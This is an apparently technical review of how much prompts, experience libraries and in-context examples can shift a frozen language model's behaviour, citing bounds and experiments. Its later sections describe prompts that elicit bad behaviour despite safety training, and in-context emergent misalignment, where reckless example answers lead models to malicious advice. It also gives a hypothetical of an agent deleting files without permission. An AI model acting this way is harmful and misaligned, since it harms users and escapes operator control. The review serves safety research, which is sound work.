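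A minimum probability for every action would make the support claim useful. *SkillShift-Bench* (2026), a study of web agents that learn skills, assumes in its theoretical analysis that the reference policy gives every action in a fixed set at least some probability π_min. No action can then become more than 1/π_min times as likely, so the divergence for each action is at most ln(1/π_min), or 6.9 nats if the minimum is one in a thousand. But the study doesn't derive this minimum from a language model. Token probabilities multiply over a whole answer, so any minimum that a softmax gives is far too small for a useful bound.

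Many deployed systems do not sample from the full softmax. With top-k sampling, the software keeps only the k most probable tokens. With top-p sampling, it keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities add up to p. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) formally defines the top-p rule, which rescales the probabilities of the tokens it keeps and sets the rest to zero. If a new lesson moves a token from 21st place to first and k = 20, the divergence is infinite, because the base policy gives that token zero probability while the adapted policy may choose it most of the time.

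HERA's temperature settings raise a related problem. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the top choices. Li and Ramakrishnan generate the attempts that HERA learns from at temperature 0.9, but evaluate it at 0.3 on unfamiliar kinds of question and at 0 on familiar ones. If the choice about validation depends on one token, and the 99% and 1% are its probabilities at temperature 1, the reversal amounts to about 15 nats at temperature 0.3. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so each context allows only one plan per question, and any change of plan falls outside the old support.

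HERA can also create a new agent when its plans keep failing, and insert that agent after the one that failed. No valid plan could have included the new agent before HERA created it.

### The comparison with unconstrained training

Li and Ramakrishnan are right that training without a penalty can go wrong, as the cases of collapse show, but it doesn't always. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, on mathematics, science questions and tool use. They used GRPO with no KL penalty and rewarded only success. As the model improved at a new task, its scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts made it lose much more of its earlier skill.

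They also ran a smaller experiment with an image classifier, which they could train to convergence. RL without a penalty again moved the model less in KL divergence than supervised fine-tuning did. The R² of 0.96 that Lambert reports comes from this classifier; for the language models it was 0.71. None of these experiments included a frozen model, so they cannot show whether a frozen model's behaviour would move less. They do show that a model can be stable without frozen weights.

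Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the small shift to the source of the training data. GRPO learns from the model's own outputs, which already have a reasonable probability, and reweights them gradually. This suggests a better argument for HERA and the Tencent method than the one in the appendix, because both also learn from the model's own attempts. If a system returned the best of five attempts, no answer could become more than five times as likely, and the divergence could not exceed ln 5, or about 1.6 nats. The Tencent method generates five attempts per question, but it then writes a lesson about them and uses that lesson on other questions, so this limit does not apply to the lesson's effect.

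### What the two papers measured

In their main text, Li and Ramakrishnan call the link to a KL constraint "analogous", as the Tencent team does. The analogy is reasonable because in both cases the new policy is a reweighting of an old one, but the main experiments in both papers did not measure this link.

The Tencent results put only a loose bound on how far the policy moved from the base model. On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the learned library raised accuracy from 67.9% to 73.3%. That change in accuracy implies that the policy moved by at least 0.007 nats on average, but it sets no upper limit.

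Li and Ramakrishnan track the entropy of the transitions between agents, which measures how varied the sequence of agents is. It rises and then settles at an intermediate level, which is some evidence against collapse. But a policy can move far without its entropy changing. In the validation example, entropy is 0.056 nats both before and after the reversal. They also report that HERA's plans start with few agents, grow to include more, and then shrink to compact chains. The orchestrator's behaviour evidently changed during learning, though these figures cannot be converted into a KL divergence.

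### What fixed weights do guarantee

Fixed weights make the adaptation reversible. If an operator removes the library and restores the original prompts, the base policy returns exactly, because the weights never changed. A team that retrains a model can also restore the original, but only if it has kept a copy of the old weights.

To get this benefit, the operator has to remove everything added during adaptation, including revised prompts, new agents, stored summaries and earlier answers still in the conversation. Removing text does not restore a deleted file or recover a refund already paid. Individual answers may also differ slightly after restoration. Cohen and colleagues found that grouping test questions into different batches changes the order of arithmetic on the graphics processor, which changes the rounding. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks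 and therefore the rest of the answer.

Requests that never include the new context are also unaffected. If the refund shop adds its generous decisions only to refund requests, the same model will answer delivery questions exactly as before. A weight update, by contrast, changes the weights used for every later request. The Tencent team relies on this separation when it proposes a different library for each field, all used with one frozen model. But if the operator puts a library in the system prompt for every conversation, the model's policy changes in all of them.

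Finally, fixed weights limit a model to the set of policies its possible contexts produce, one per context. Korbak and colleagues similarly point out that in training, the ideal policy for a given reward may be one that no setting of the weights can represent. A frozen model has even fewer policies available, and it cannot do a task that requires a policy outside that set.

Fixed weights limit what the model can do, but they do not keep it near its starting behaviour. The collection includes the policy that validates evidence and the one that skips validation, if some context brings out each. It also includes the Olmo policy that almost never gave harmful answers and the one that often did. Testing a model under one context covers only one policy in the collection.

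## Working out how far a context can move a model

An operator would like a theorem that gives a useful upper bound on how far a given context can shift a given model. The closest published result covers only a heavily simplified model. Another bound holds for every language model but is usually far too loose to help. Other theorems show how large the shift can be rather than limiting it.

### One step in a simplified model

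Modern language models are transformers, and a context influences a transformer's answer through attention. At each position in the text, an attention layer gives every earlier position a weight and takes a weighted sum of vectors from those positions. The result feeds into the hidden state, a list of numbers from which the last layer computes the logits.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, analyse a model with one attention layer and an output layer. Its context holds N earlier outputs for the same task, each with a score. They represent output i as a vector yᵢ and its score as a number rᵢ, and they choose the weights so that the attention on each output equals its score. Reading the context then moves the hidden state from h to h + Δh, where

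Δh = (η/N) Σ rᵢ yᵢ

and η is a step size. This resembles a step of REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm that changes the weights to make each sampled output more likely in proportion to its score. The match is exact only if the scores are measured from their average and the output layer compares the hidden state directly with each output's vector.

The base policy here is the model's policy for the same task without the scored outputs. Kaneko and Baldwin prove that

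KL(adapted ‖ base) ≤ ½ Λ (η × r_max × y_max)²,

where r_max is the largest score in absolute value and y_max is the length of the longest output vector. Λ measures how strongly the output probabilities respond to the hidden state. It is the largest variance that a step of length one can produce in the logits, anywhere on the straight line from h to h + Δh.

An average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, so the step Δh has length at most η × r_max × y_max. Adding Δh to the hidden state changes each output's logit, which reweights the base policy much as a logit bias does. The divergence is therefore an integral of t times a variance, from t = 0 to 1, like the one Cohen and colleagues derived. The variance is at most Λ times the squared length of Δh, and the integral of t from 0 to 1 is ½, so the divergence is at most ½Λ times the squared length of Δh.

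The bound grows with the square of the distance moved, so repeated steps in the same direction raise it quickly. With Λ = 1, one step of length 0.5 gives a bound of 0.125 nats. Ten consecutive steps of that length in the same direction cover a length of 5 and raise the bound to 12.5 nats. Steps could add up over rounds of adaptation, or within a single reading, since a large model has dozens of attention layers and each can move the hidden state again.

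Kaneko and Baldwin state that their theorem covers only one update. It does not bound the cumulative shift over repeated rounds or show that the model optimises a hidden objective with a KL penalty. They call the result an analogy to a trust region, a limit that some RL algorithms place on each update. The theorem is far from enough to support Li and Ramakrishnan's "implicit KL anchor".

Applying the bound to a real model is also difficult, because η can't be looked up. In the construction, the weights include the factor η/N, so they would have to change whenever the number of examples changed. If the weights stayed frozen, doubling the number of examples could double the step and quadruple the bound. A second construction in the paper avoids this problem by using softmax attention, as real models do. Its attention weights sum to one, so the step can't be longer than y_max, however many examples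 the context holds.

The bound also depends on the units of the scores. Writing a score as 82 instead of 0.82 multiplies r_max by 100 and the bound by 10,000, unless η changes to compensate. Real models seem much less sensitive to the format. On a reading task, ten rounds of scored attempts raised accuracy (F1) by 0.19 with decimal scores and by 0.18 with percentages.

### Testing the theory on trained models

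Kaneko and Baldwin looked for behaviour similar to that of their construction in five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks. They do not claim that trained models contain the construction itself. For each prompt they sampled eight outputs, scored them, put them in the context with their scores, and measured how the log-probability of each output changed. Higher-scoring outputs tended to gain more, and the rank correlation between score and change was between 0.44 and 0.74 for every model and task.

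They then shuffled the scores among the same outputs, and the correlations fell to between −0.03 and 0.04, so the models were responding to the scores and not just recognising good outputs. Some attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer) tracked the scores especially closely. Halving the output of these heads weakened the correlation by 31–42%, compared with at most 4% for randomly chosen heads.

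When the context grew from 2 to 32 examples, the change in each example's log-probability shrank roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples. Each example has less influence in a longer context, but longer contexts are not necessarily safer. The KL bound does not depend on N, and 32 examples that all push the same way can still produce a full-length step.

Finally, Kaneko and Baldwin compared the effect of the context with that of training. They used the same eight samples to apply one REINFORCE step to the weights, then measured the cosine similarity between the resulting changes in log-probability and those from the context. Cosine similarity is 1 when two sets of changes point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. It was above 0.45 for every model and task at the main learning rate. At a learning rate ten times smaller, it averaged 0.41 with four samples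 and 0.44 with eight.

Cosine similarity and rank correlation both ignore the size of a change. These experiments are good evidence that scored examples push a model in roughly the direction that training would. They do not measure the KL divergence, so the bound on it remains untested in trained models.

### A bound from the probability of the context

A more elementary bound needs no simplified model. Let P(c) be the probability that the model would itself write the context c at the place where c stands. Now consider every text of the same length that the model might have written there instead. Weight the continuation of each text by the probability of that text, and call the resulting mixture the average continuation, P_avg. Since c is one of the texts in the mixture,

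P_avg(y) ≥ P(c) × P(y | c)

for every continuation y. No continuation can therefore be more than 1/P(c) times as likely after c as it is on average. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithms of these ratios, so

KL(P(· | c) ‖ P_avg) ≤ −ln P(c).

The quantity −ln P(c) is the surprisal of the context, which is large when the model finds the text unlikely.

The bound can be useful when c is short and the model is reasonably likely to write it unprompted. The pretrained Olmo model that Wang, Dravid and colleagues tested began its answers with a particular two-token opening 14% of the time. On a problem where the probability is 0.14, forcing that opening moves the rest of the answer by at most 1.97 nats, and no outcome can become more than about seven times as likely. The rise in accuracy from 42% to 78% implies a shift of at least 0.27 nats, well within the limit. The baseline is also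 the natural one here, because the average continuation is what the model writes when no opening is forced.

For a system prompt, the baseline is the model's average continuation over all the system prompts of that length that it might have generated. It is not the continuation under an empty prompt or under the operator's previous prompt. Two prompts can each satisfy the bound even if the model, given one of them, would almost never write what it usually writes given the other. The bound therefore doesn't limit how far the model's output can shift when an operator replaces one system prompt with another.

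The limit loosens as the context gets longer. If the model gives each token of an instruction a probability of one in ten, the surprisal is 2.3 nats per token. A 20-token instruction then has a limit of 46 nats, enough to allow an act with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to become certain. A library of 1,000 tokens has a limit of 2,300 nats. By contrast, the reworded prompts that Melamed and colleagues compared were 13 to 19 nats apart.

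Unusual text has an even higher surprisal. *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models* (Melamed, McCabe and Huang, 2025) found that machine-optimised prompts rely on tokens that are rare in the training data, so the bound is likely to be especially loose for them. Surprisal is also a poor guide to how much a text changes the model's behaviour. Twenty random digits have a surprisal of about 46 nats too, and they might not change a single decision.

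### Behaviours the model already gives some probability

The same reasoning works for behaviours as well as texts. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's policy P as a mixture of two components,

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊,

where P₋ behaves badly in some respect, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad component before any prompt. Since P₋ is one term in the mixture, KL(P₋ ‖ P) is at most ln(1/α). From experiments with Llama 2 models, they estimate that ln(1/α) is between 18 and 30 for behaviours such as agreeableness. That puts α somewhere between one in 66 million and one in 11 trillion, and it is a ceiling so high that it excludes very little.

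Their main theorem is that, however small α is, some prompt brings the model's behaviour close to that of P₋. They rate behaviour from −1 to +1. To bring the model's average rating within ε of the worst component's guaranteed level, or below it, a prompt of

(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is long enough. Here β is a lower limit on how many nats of evidence each sentence written by P₋ gives, on average, that it came from P₋ and not from P₊. Wolf and colleagues estimate β at 5 to 20. With ε = 0.1 and the least favourable of these values, seven sentences are enough.

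Making the bad component rarer through training adds little protection, because the length that the theorem guarantees to be enough grows only logarithmically as the component becomes rarer. Making it a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences to this length, or between a third of a sentence and one and a half. A protective system prompt helps more. Under some further assumptions, this length grows in proportion to the length of the system prompt, but it remains finite.

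The theorem depends on strong assumptions. Any policy can be written as a mixture, but the theorem requires that the components remain distinguishable however long the text becomes, and that P₋ behave badly after every possible prompt. No one can extract such components from a real model. Wolf and colleagues used models fine-tuned on statements of one kind as stand-ins, so their values of α and β are rough. The theorem also proves only that a suitable prompt exists, not how often ordinary examples or lessons would have the same effect.

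### How the shift grows as the context gets longer

Wolf and colleagues' argument is one of several that treat in-context learning as Bayesian inference. The model starts with a prior over the kinds of text it might be reading, and each new sentence is evidence. If every sentence adds 5 nats of evidence for a component whose prior weight α satisfies ln(1/α) = 20, the component's weight is 0.7% after three sentences, 50% after four and 99.3% after five, so a test after the third sentence would detect almost none of the change.

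Wolf and colleagues predict this kind of S-shaped curve, centred at ln(1/α)/β sentences. They used the KL divergence to estimate that the centre for Llama 2 13B Chat was three sentences, and the model's behaviour changed after a similar number. A protective prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

A different prior can make the shift gradual. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) considers predictors pretrained on flips of coins whose bias is uniformly random. With an empty context, the ideal predictor gives heads a probability of 50%. This rises to 90% after eight heads in a row, a shift of 0.37 nats for the next flip, and to 99% after 98 heads in a row. The shift for one flip never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

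The prior also restricts which policies a context can bring out. Suppose the new task uses only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time. No sequence of flips makes the predictor treat these as the only possibilities. In the paper's experiments, even soft prompts, which use freely chosen vectors in place of words, did not overcome this limit, though they improved predictions. Changing the weights gave more flexibility.

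Other theories treat in-context learning as implicit gradient descent, in which the examples act as training data for an update inside the hidden state. Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a transformer can perform such updates using examples with known answers, and Kaneko and Baldwin extended the idea from known answers to scores. Their construction averages the update over the examples, so thirty-two equally strong examples that favor the same change move the model no further than two such examples would.

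A growing experience library would have different effects under the two views. If evidence accumulates, each consistent lesson moves the model further until one component dominates. If the model averages, extra lessons of the same kind add little. The 1/N pattern that Kaneko and Baldwin found fits averaging, but their contexts mixed good and bad outputs. Their measurements don't settle what happens in the harder case, where every lesson in the library recommends the same thing.

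### Outputs that short prompts can reach

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, ask which outputs a model can be made to produce with a prompt of a given length. They call these outputs the reachable set, an idea borrowed from control theory, which studies how to steer physical systems with input signals. Three of these researchers later co-wrote *Prompt Baking*.

Their theorem limits which outputs a prompt of k tokens can produce from one attention layer that also receives some fixed text. The layer's output at each position is the sum of one part from the fixed text and one from the prompt. To reach a target output, the prompt has to cancel any component of the fixed text's part that points away from the target. No prompt of k tokens can do this if that component is larger than kγ, where γ depends on the layer's weights, the fixed text and the maximum size of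 a prompt token's vector.

Anyone with the weights can compute this limit. But it grows in proportion to k, so it restricts longer prompts less. It also applies to the vectors inside one layer, so it doesn't identify any sentence or action that a whole model can never produce.

For whole models, the team used an automated search for prompts of up to ten tokens that would make a chosen token the most likely one to follow a passage from Wikipedia. They tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b. The search succeeded in over 97% of cases when the chosen token was the true next token, and in at least 85% when it was one of the 75 tokens that were most likely without the prompt.

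It did much worse on targets drawn evenly from the whole vocabulary, reaching 46% of them on Falcon-7b. But among the targets it reached, unlikely tokens did not need longer prompts than likely ones. Prompts of four tokens or fewer made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so the least likely one starts with a probability below 1 in 65,000. If a prompt raised it to 20%, the policy would have moved by at least 1.7 nats on that one token.

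Bhargava and colleagues conclude that a prompt can sometimes produce an output even when its starting probability is low. Their success rates are lower limits, because a search can miss prompts that would work. The rates also come from deliberate searches for prompts that produce a single token, run on models from 2023, so they show what is possible but not how far an ordinary instruction would move a model.

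### What prompts can and cannot express

A model also cannot always learn a new skill from its context. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) studies ordinary prompts, soft prompts and prefix-tuning, which places freely chosen vectors before the text at every layer. Prefix-tuning can do everything the other two can, so its limits also apply to them.

Their central result follows from the fact that attention weights sum to one. If the prefix takes a share a of the attention, the weights on the rest of the text shrink by a factor of 1 − a. For a prefix of one vector, the output of the layer becomes

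(1 − a) × old output + a × v,

where v is a fixed vector that depends on the prefix alone. If the layer gave one word twice as much attention as another, it still does. Retraining can change that ratio. A prefix can't, at least within the same layer, although later layers receive altered inputs and may then distribute their attention differently.

In one experiment, a small transformer had learned to sort digits in ascending order. Full retraining taught it to sort them in descending order with 85% accuracy, while adding a prefix instead gave 0% accuracy. Another small transformer had learned four tasks in equal proportion and, when nothing indicated which one was wanted, solved any given task about a quarter of the time. Adding a prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to between 90% and 98%, and the model almost never performed the other three.

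A third, deeper model had the same four skills. It learned from a prefix to sort the digits and then add one to each, with 93% accuracy. It scored only 1% at replacing each digit with the number of times it appeared, a task that none of its existing skills covered. Petrov and colleagues conclude that a context can select and combine existing skills but may be unable to teach a completely new one.

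That is a limit on ability, but a model can move a long way without learning anything new. In the four-task experiment, raising one task from 25% to 95% is a shift of at least 1.1 nats, twice the refund shop's shift. An agent that already knows how to delete files can start deleting them without permission and without any new skill. Similarly, Petrov and colleagues take prompts that make safety-trained models misbehave as a sign that the training masked the unwanted skills without removing them.

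They also warn that their models were small and the results may not carry over to large ones. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) found that prefixes do change attention patterns in large language models, and that longer prefixes change them more. The two findings are compatible if the observed change comes from attention to the prefix itself and from effects on later layers.

Several theorems seem to contradict any such limit. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2024) prove in *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* that a prefix on a single attention head can approximate any continuous function. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) constructs an eight-layer transformer with a similar property. *Ask, and it shall be given* proves that one transformer of finite size can compute any computable function, given the right prompt.

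These results are consistent because they concern models whose weights are chosen differently. In the proofs, the mathematician picks weights that make the model easy to program, as an engineer designs a computer to run any software. The 2023 result concerns a model whose weights come from ordinary training, with attention patterns suited to the tasks it has seen.

Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, go further by using random, untrained weights instead of designed ones. They prove that a one-layer attention network with such weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions, given a different soft prompt for each function. The construction trades off the size of the prompt vectors, the length of the prompt and the width of the network. An operator who can write only ordinary text has less control than this.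 Even so, the theorem shows that freezing the weights is not, in general, enough to keep a model's behaviour close to the base model's.

### Very short and very long prompts

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the most relevant recent results for hard prompts, which are made of real tokens, and arbitrary fixed weights. It proves that no transformer can solve every possible task to a given standard through hard prompts whose length is at most a fixed power of the answer's length. This is consistent with the universality theorems, which rely on soft prompts or specially built models.

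One of their corollaries seems to give the upper bound that an operator wants. It applies to prompts whose length grows more slowly than the answer's, for instance with the square root of the answer's length. For any transformer and any small number ε, once the answer is long enough, adding such a prompt changes the average log-probability per token by at most ε compared with asking the same question without it. This is because a prompt's influence fades as it becomes a smaller part of the text. Since KL divergence is an average of differences in log-probability, the per-token divergence is also at most ε if all the answers are that long.

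However, this is a per-token average, so the refund shop's 0.51 nats come to only 0.001 nats per token over a 500-token reply. Yu and colleagues note that a prompt may strongly affect the early part of an answer even when the average hardly changes, and the early part often contains the decision. The corollary also doesn't specify how long an answer has to be in any particular model.

Very long prompts have the opposite effect. When the prompt is sufficiently longer than the answer, a given answer has almost the same probability for any two questions of equal length that end in the same token. Yu and colleagues call this the "prompt dominating answer phenomenon". In an experience library, it would mean that the accumulated lessons determine the answer almost regardless of the request. The theorem doesn't give the length at which this begins in a real model, so an operator who puts 50,000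 tokens of lessons before a 200-token question has to check whether different questions still get different answers.

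## Adding examples and scored attempts to the context

Experiments can measure how much twenty past decisions in the context change a particular model's behavior, which none of these theorems can predict. Examples suit experiments well because a researcher can change one detail, such as a score, and keep the rest of the context the same.

A person picks the examples, or a search program retrieves past cases that resemble the new one. A template turns each case into text, usually the input followed by the answer, and the software places these texts ahead of the new task. With scored attempts, the software adds each new attempt and its score to the context before the model tries again. When the attempts no longer all fit, the designer has to decide whether to show the best ones, the latest ones or a random selection.

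### What the scores contribute

If in-context reinforcement learning relies on the scores in the context, as its name suggests, it should fail when those scores are false. Kwon, Koh and colleagues at KAIST tested this prediction in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (2026).

The researchers tested Qwen-3.5-9B, an open model with about nine billion weights, on 40 tasks from each of three benchmarks. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ are collections of short Python problems, scored by the share of tests a program passes. ScienceWorld simulates school science lessons in text, and the model works through each task one action at a time. The model made 50 attempts at each coding problem and 10 at each ScienceWorld task, and it never saw more than ten earlier attempts at once. In one version, the model saw earlier attempts with their true scores. In the others, the researchers flipped the scores so that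 the worst attempt appeared best, replaced them with random ones, or left them out. In a control condition, the model saw no earlier attempts.

With true scores, the model did clearly better than the control on all three benchmarks. It did about as well with random scores or with none. The average final scores differed by less than 4% of each benchmark's range, and none of the differences was statistically significant. With flipped scores, the model did slightly worse on the coding problems but still much better than the control. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the tests could not exclude a small benefit from true scores.

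They then fixed the stored attempts so that only the scores varied. Six models, including Qwen-3-4B and GPT-5-mini, each saw five attempts at 30 problems from each coding benchmark, for a total of 360 model-problem pairs. In 213 pairs, showing attempts with true scores did not help compared with showing no attempts. In 133, it helped, but random or flipped scores helped at least as much. True scores helped more than both random and flipped scores in only 14 pairs.

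The low count of 14 may make scores look less useful than they are. If scores had no effect and no two versions ever tied, true scores would do best by chance in at least a third of the 147 pairs that improved, or about 49. The much lower count suggests that ties were common, perhaps because every version solved the easier problems, and ties don't show whether the scores mattered. The wording of the scores also made a difference in ScienceWorld, where flipping them hurt performance noticeably more when the team replaced the numbers with words such as "partial success".

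### Copying from the context

For each coding problem, Kwon and colleagues stored ten attempts, generated 500 new programs under each condition, and counted how many had the same structure as a stored attempt.

| What the context held | New programs matching a stored attempt |
|---|---|
| The problem only | 16.3% |
| Ten attempts without scores | 34.3% |
| Ten attempts with true scores | 30.5% |
| Ten attempts, all scored zero | about 27% |
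| True scores and an instruction to try something different | about 30% |
| True scores, with the best attempt moved to the end | 41.9% |
| A written summary instead of the attempts | about 12% |

Some new programs matched a stored attempt even when the context contained no attempts, because the same model had written both. Adding the attempts to the context roughly doubled the share of new programs that matched. Most of the copying remained when every attempt was marked as a failure, and when the model was explicitly told to go in a different direction. Position and repetition had larger effects. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the rate at which the model copied it from 3.0% to more than 13%, and adding five extra copies of it raised the rate to 22.8%. A written summary produced no extra copying, which is one argument for storing lessons instead of raw attempts.

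The model copied bad attempts at least as readily as good ones. Showing the lowest-scoring attempt without its score raised its log-probability by 0.416 nats per token, compared with 0.162 for the highest-scoring one. Labelling the bad attempt as the best added 0.058 nats, or 14% of the effect of showing it. Kwon and colleagues use that percentage to summarize how little the scores matter. The difference between labelling the attempt truthfully and labelling it as the best is larger, at 0.114 nats or 27%, but showing the attempt still had several times the effect of changing its label. These figures all come from Qwen-3.5-9B, and other models may copy more or less.

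This is compatible with Kaneko and Baldwin's finding that higher-scoring attempts tend to gain more probability, since the gains can follow the order of the scores even if the scores explain little of how large the gains are. They also listed the attempts from lowest to highest score, so some of the correlation they found may come from each attempt's position in the list. Shuffling the scores but leaving the attempts in place would not rule this out.

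Broken stored attempts served as well as intact ones, as long as they were attempts at the same problem. On the MBPP problems, the model averaged 0.245 with attempts from an earlier run in its context. The average was 0.243 after the team shuffled the attempts' lines, 0.251 after it spliced different programs together, and 0.242 after it inserted a syntax error into each attempt. With attempts at a different problem, the average fell to 0.122.

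How close a model stays to its base policy depends a lot on who wrote the text it copies. Suppose a model always answered by copying one of its ten stored attempts at random. Each attempt is a draw from the base policy, so across many separately collected memories the copies would follow the base policy exactly. Within any one memory, the model would have only ten answers to choose from. It would lose variety, but it would not do anything the base policy never does. Storing the copies narrows the choice further, because an answer copied early takes up more places in the list and becomes more likely to be copied again. Two installations of the same system could then settle on different answers.

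Real models do more than copy, but to the extent that copying drives the gains, a model that sees only its own attempts should stay close to its existing behavior. Kwon and colleagues similarly say that the method succeeds mostly on tasks where a capable model could already produce good attempts.

Examples the model didn't write aren't tied to the base policy in this way. If the refund shop's staff wrote the twenty generous decisions, the model may have been unlikely to write any of them, and the procedure doesn't limit how much the staff's habits can differ from the model's.

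### From a few examples to many

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, measured how behaviour changes as examples accumulate. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question, they placed up to 128 exchanges in which the assistant answered as a particular character would, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The model's answers changed slowly at first, then switched to the character's over a fairly narrow range of example counts, after which further examples had little effect.

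Their explanation is Bayesian, like that of Wolf and colleagues, except that each further example counts for less than the one before. The log-odds of an in-character answer rise with the number of examples raised to a power less than one. If the log-odds start at −6 and rise by the square root of the number of examples, the probability of an in-character answer is 5% after 9 examples, 50% after 36 and 95% after 81.

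The fitted curves predicted held-out measurements well, with an average correlation of 0.98. But the team chose behaviours that it expected the model to adopt almost completely within 128 examples, so the experiment is good evidence about the shape of such a switch but much weaker evidence about how often ordinary examples cause one.

### Narrow examples and unrelated questions

Examples on one subject can change a model's behavior on others, an effect researchers first found in training. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on insecure code made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, a result known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect from bad advice on subjects including health, law and car maintenance, with about 6,000 examples for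 each. After training on the car advice, the model was asked for quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank.

Afonin and colleagues reported in *Emergent misalignment via in-context learning* (2025) that narrow examples in the context can produce broad misalignment with no weight update. They attributed this to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that instructions to prioritize the context made the effect stronger.

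Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, followed this up with tighter controls. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight questions with reckless answers, all about finance or all about extreme sports, then asked it one of 64 test questions. They used ten separate sets of eight examples for each subject. Claude Opus 4.8 graded Gemini's answers for alignment and coherence, and incoherent answers did not count as misaligned.

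With the finance examples in the context, 30.6% of the answers were misaligned. When the same reckless answers appeared as extracts from documents, the rate was 0.6%. For the sports examples, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. If the base policy is the model with the finance extracts in its context, the examples moved it by at least 0.95 nats per answer, nearly twice the shift in the refund shop. The figure is a lower bound because it is based only on whether each answer was misaligned.

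On the 35 test questions unrelated to money or physical danger, the finance examples still produced misaligned answers 28.6% of the time, compared with 1.1% for the documents. Human annotators, who didn't know which condition an answer came from, judged 31.3% of the sampled answers from the finance examples to be misaligned and none of those from the finance documents.

Liu and colleagues next varied the presentation and found that the effect required both harmful content and a cue to continue it. The rate of misaligned answers was zero when they labelled the same question-and-answer pairs as examples of what not to do, so the layout alone did not cause the effect. When they presented the pairs as a log of earlier assistant answers, the rate was 3.9%, and it rose to 52.3% when they asked the model to continue in the same style. The same request raised the rate for documents from zero to 68.0%.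 When they paired the request with sensible advice of matching length, no answer was misaligned.

Who appears to have written the text can matter too. When asked to continue, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time if the reckless finance advice appeared as its own earlier answers, but only 1.0% of the time if it appeared as tool output. Gemini followed the request in both cases. Software that merges tool results and earlier answers into one block of text therefore removes a distinction that some models use.

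When Liu and colleagues gave Gemini more examples from one finance set, its misalignment rate fell from about 40% with two to eight examples to 9.4% with 32 and 7.8% with 64, as the model refused more often. Bigelow and colleagues found the opposite trend. Liu and colleagues ran this test on only one set, so the decline could come from the particular examples added later or from the length of the prompt.

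The effect also varies greatly between models. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time after the finance examples. Kimi K2.5 was almost unaffected by them but reached 6.2% after examples that stated false beliefs. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers, but the team collected only 32 answers per condition from each, so a true rate of up to about 10% could have gone undetected. A range of open Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent effect either, even with 128 examples in some cases. They mostly refused or became incoherent. An operator therefore can't tell from the results on Gemini or GPT-5.5 whether another model has this weakness.

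### Examples that contradict training

The resistant models in that study may have resisted the examples because of safety training, but models can also resist examples on harmless subjects. A common test is to show a model film reviews with the labels reversed, so that every favourable review is marked "negative", and then ask it to label new ones. The model will keep labelling correctly if it relies on what it learned in training, but will score well below 50% if it follows the examples.

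Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, ran this reversed-label test on several tasks with 16 examples per label. The small models' accuracy fell only slightly. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, then one of OpenAI's larger models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the reversed labels most of the time. Instruction training made models more resistant to the reversed labels. The accuracy of Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while its instruction-trained versions never fell clearly below chance.

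More recent small models follow reversed labels in their examples more readily, though not consistently. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct labelled 90.4% of film reviews correctly with no examples, 92.5% with eight correctly labelled examples and 47.4% with eight whose labels were reversed. With a single reversed example, it lost only 5 to 10 percentage points.

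Krishna Kumar concludes that a few examples cannot override what labels mean to models of this size, and he reports an "override rate" of exactly zero. That rate is zero by definition, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the reversed one, which is impossible. The accuracy figures do show that the model failed to learn the reversed rule. However, it still changed its label on at least 43% of the reviews, so it did not stay close to the base policy.

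Larger models can be better than smaller ones at following examples that contradict patterns learned in training. In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) edited pictures to contradict such patterns, for instance by giving a peacock three legs. Models often answered "two" when asked how many legs were visible. The team then placed 16 pictures with correct answers before each question. Accuracy on the edited pictures rose by 27.2 points for the 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and by 15.1 points for the 32-billion version. The 4- and 8-billion versions gained less.

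On ordinary pictures, the overall accuracy of the two larger models changed by no more than three points, so the examples mostly affected cases where training had led the models to wrong answers. However, both models became 6 to 7 points worse at counting the legs of ordinary animals.

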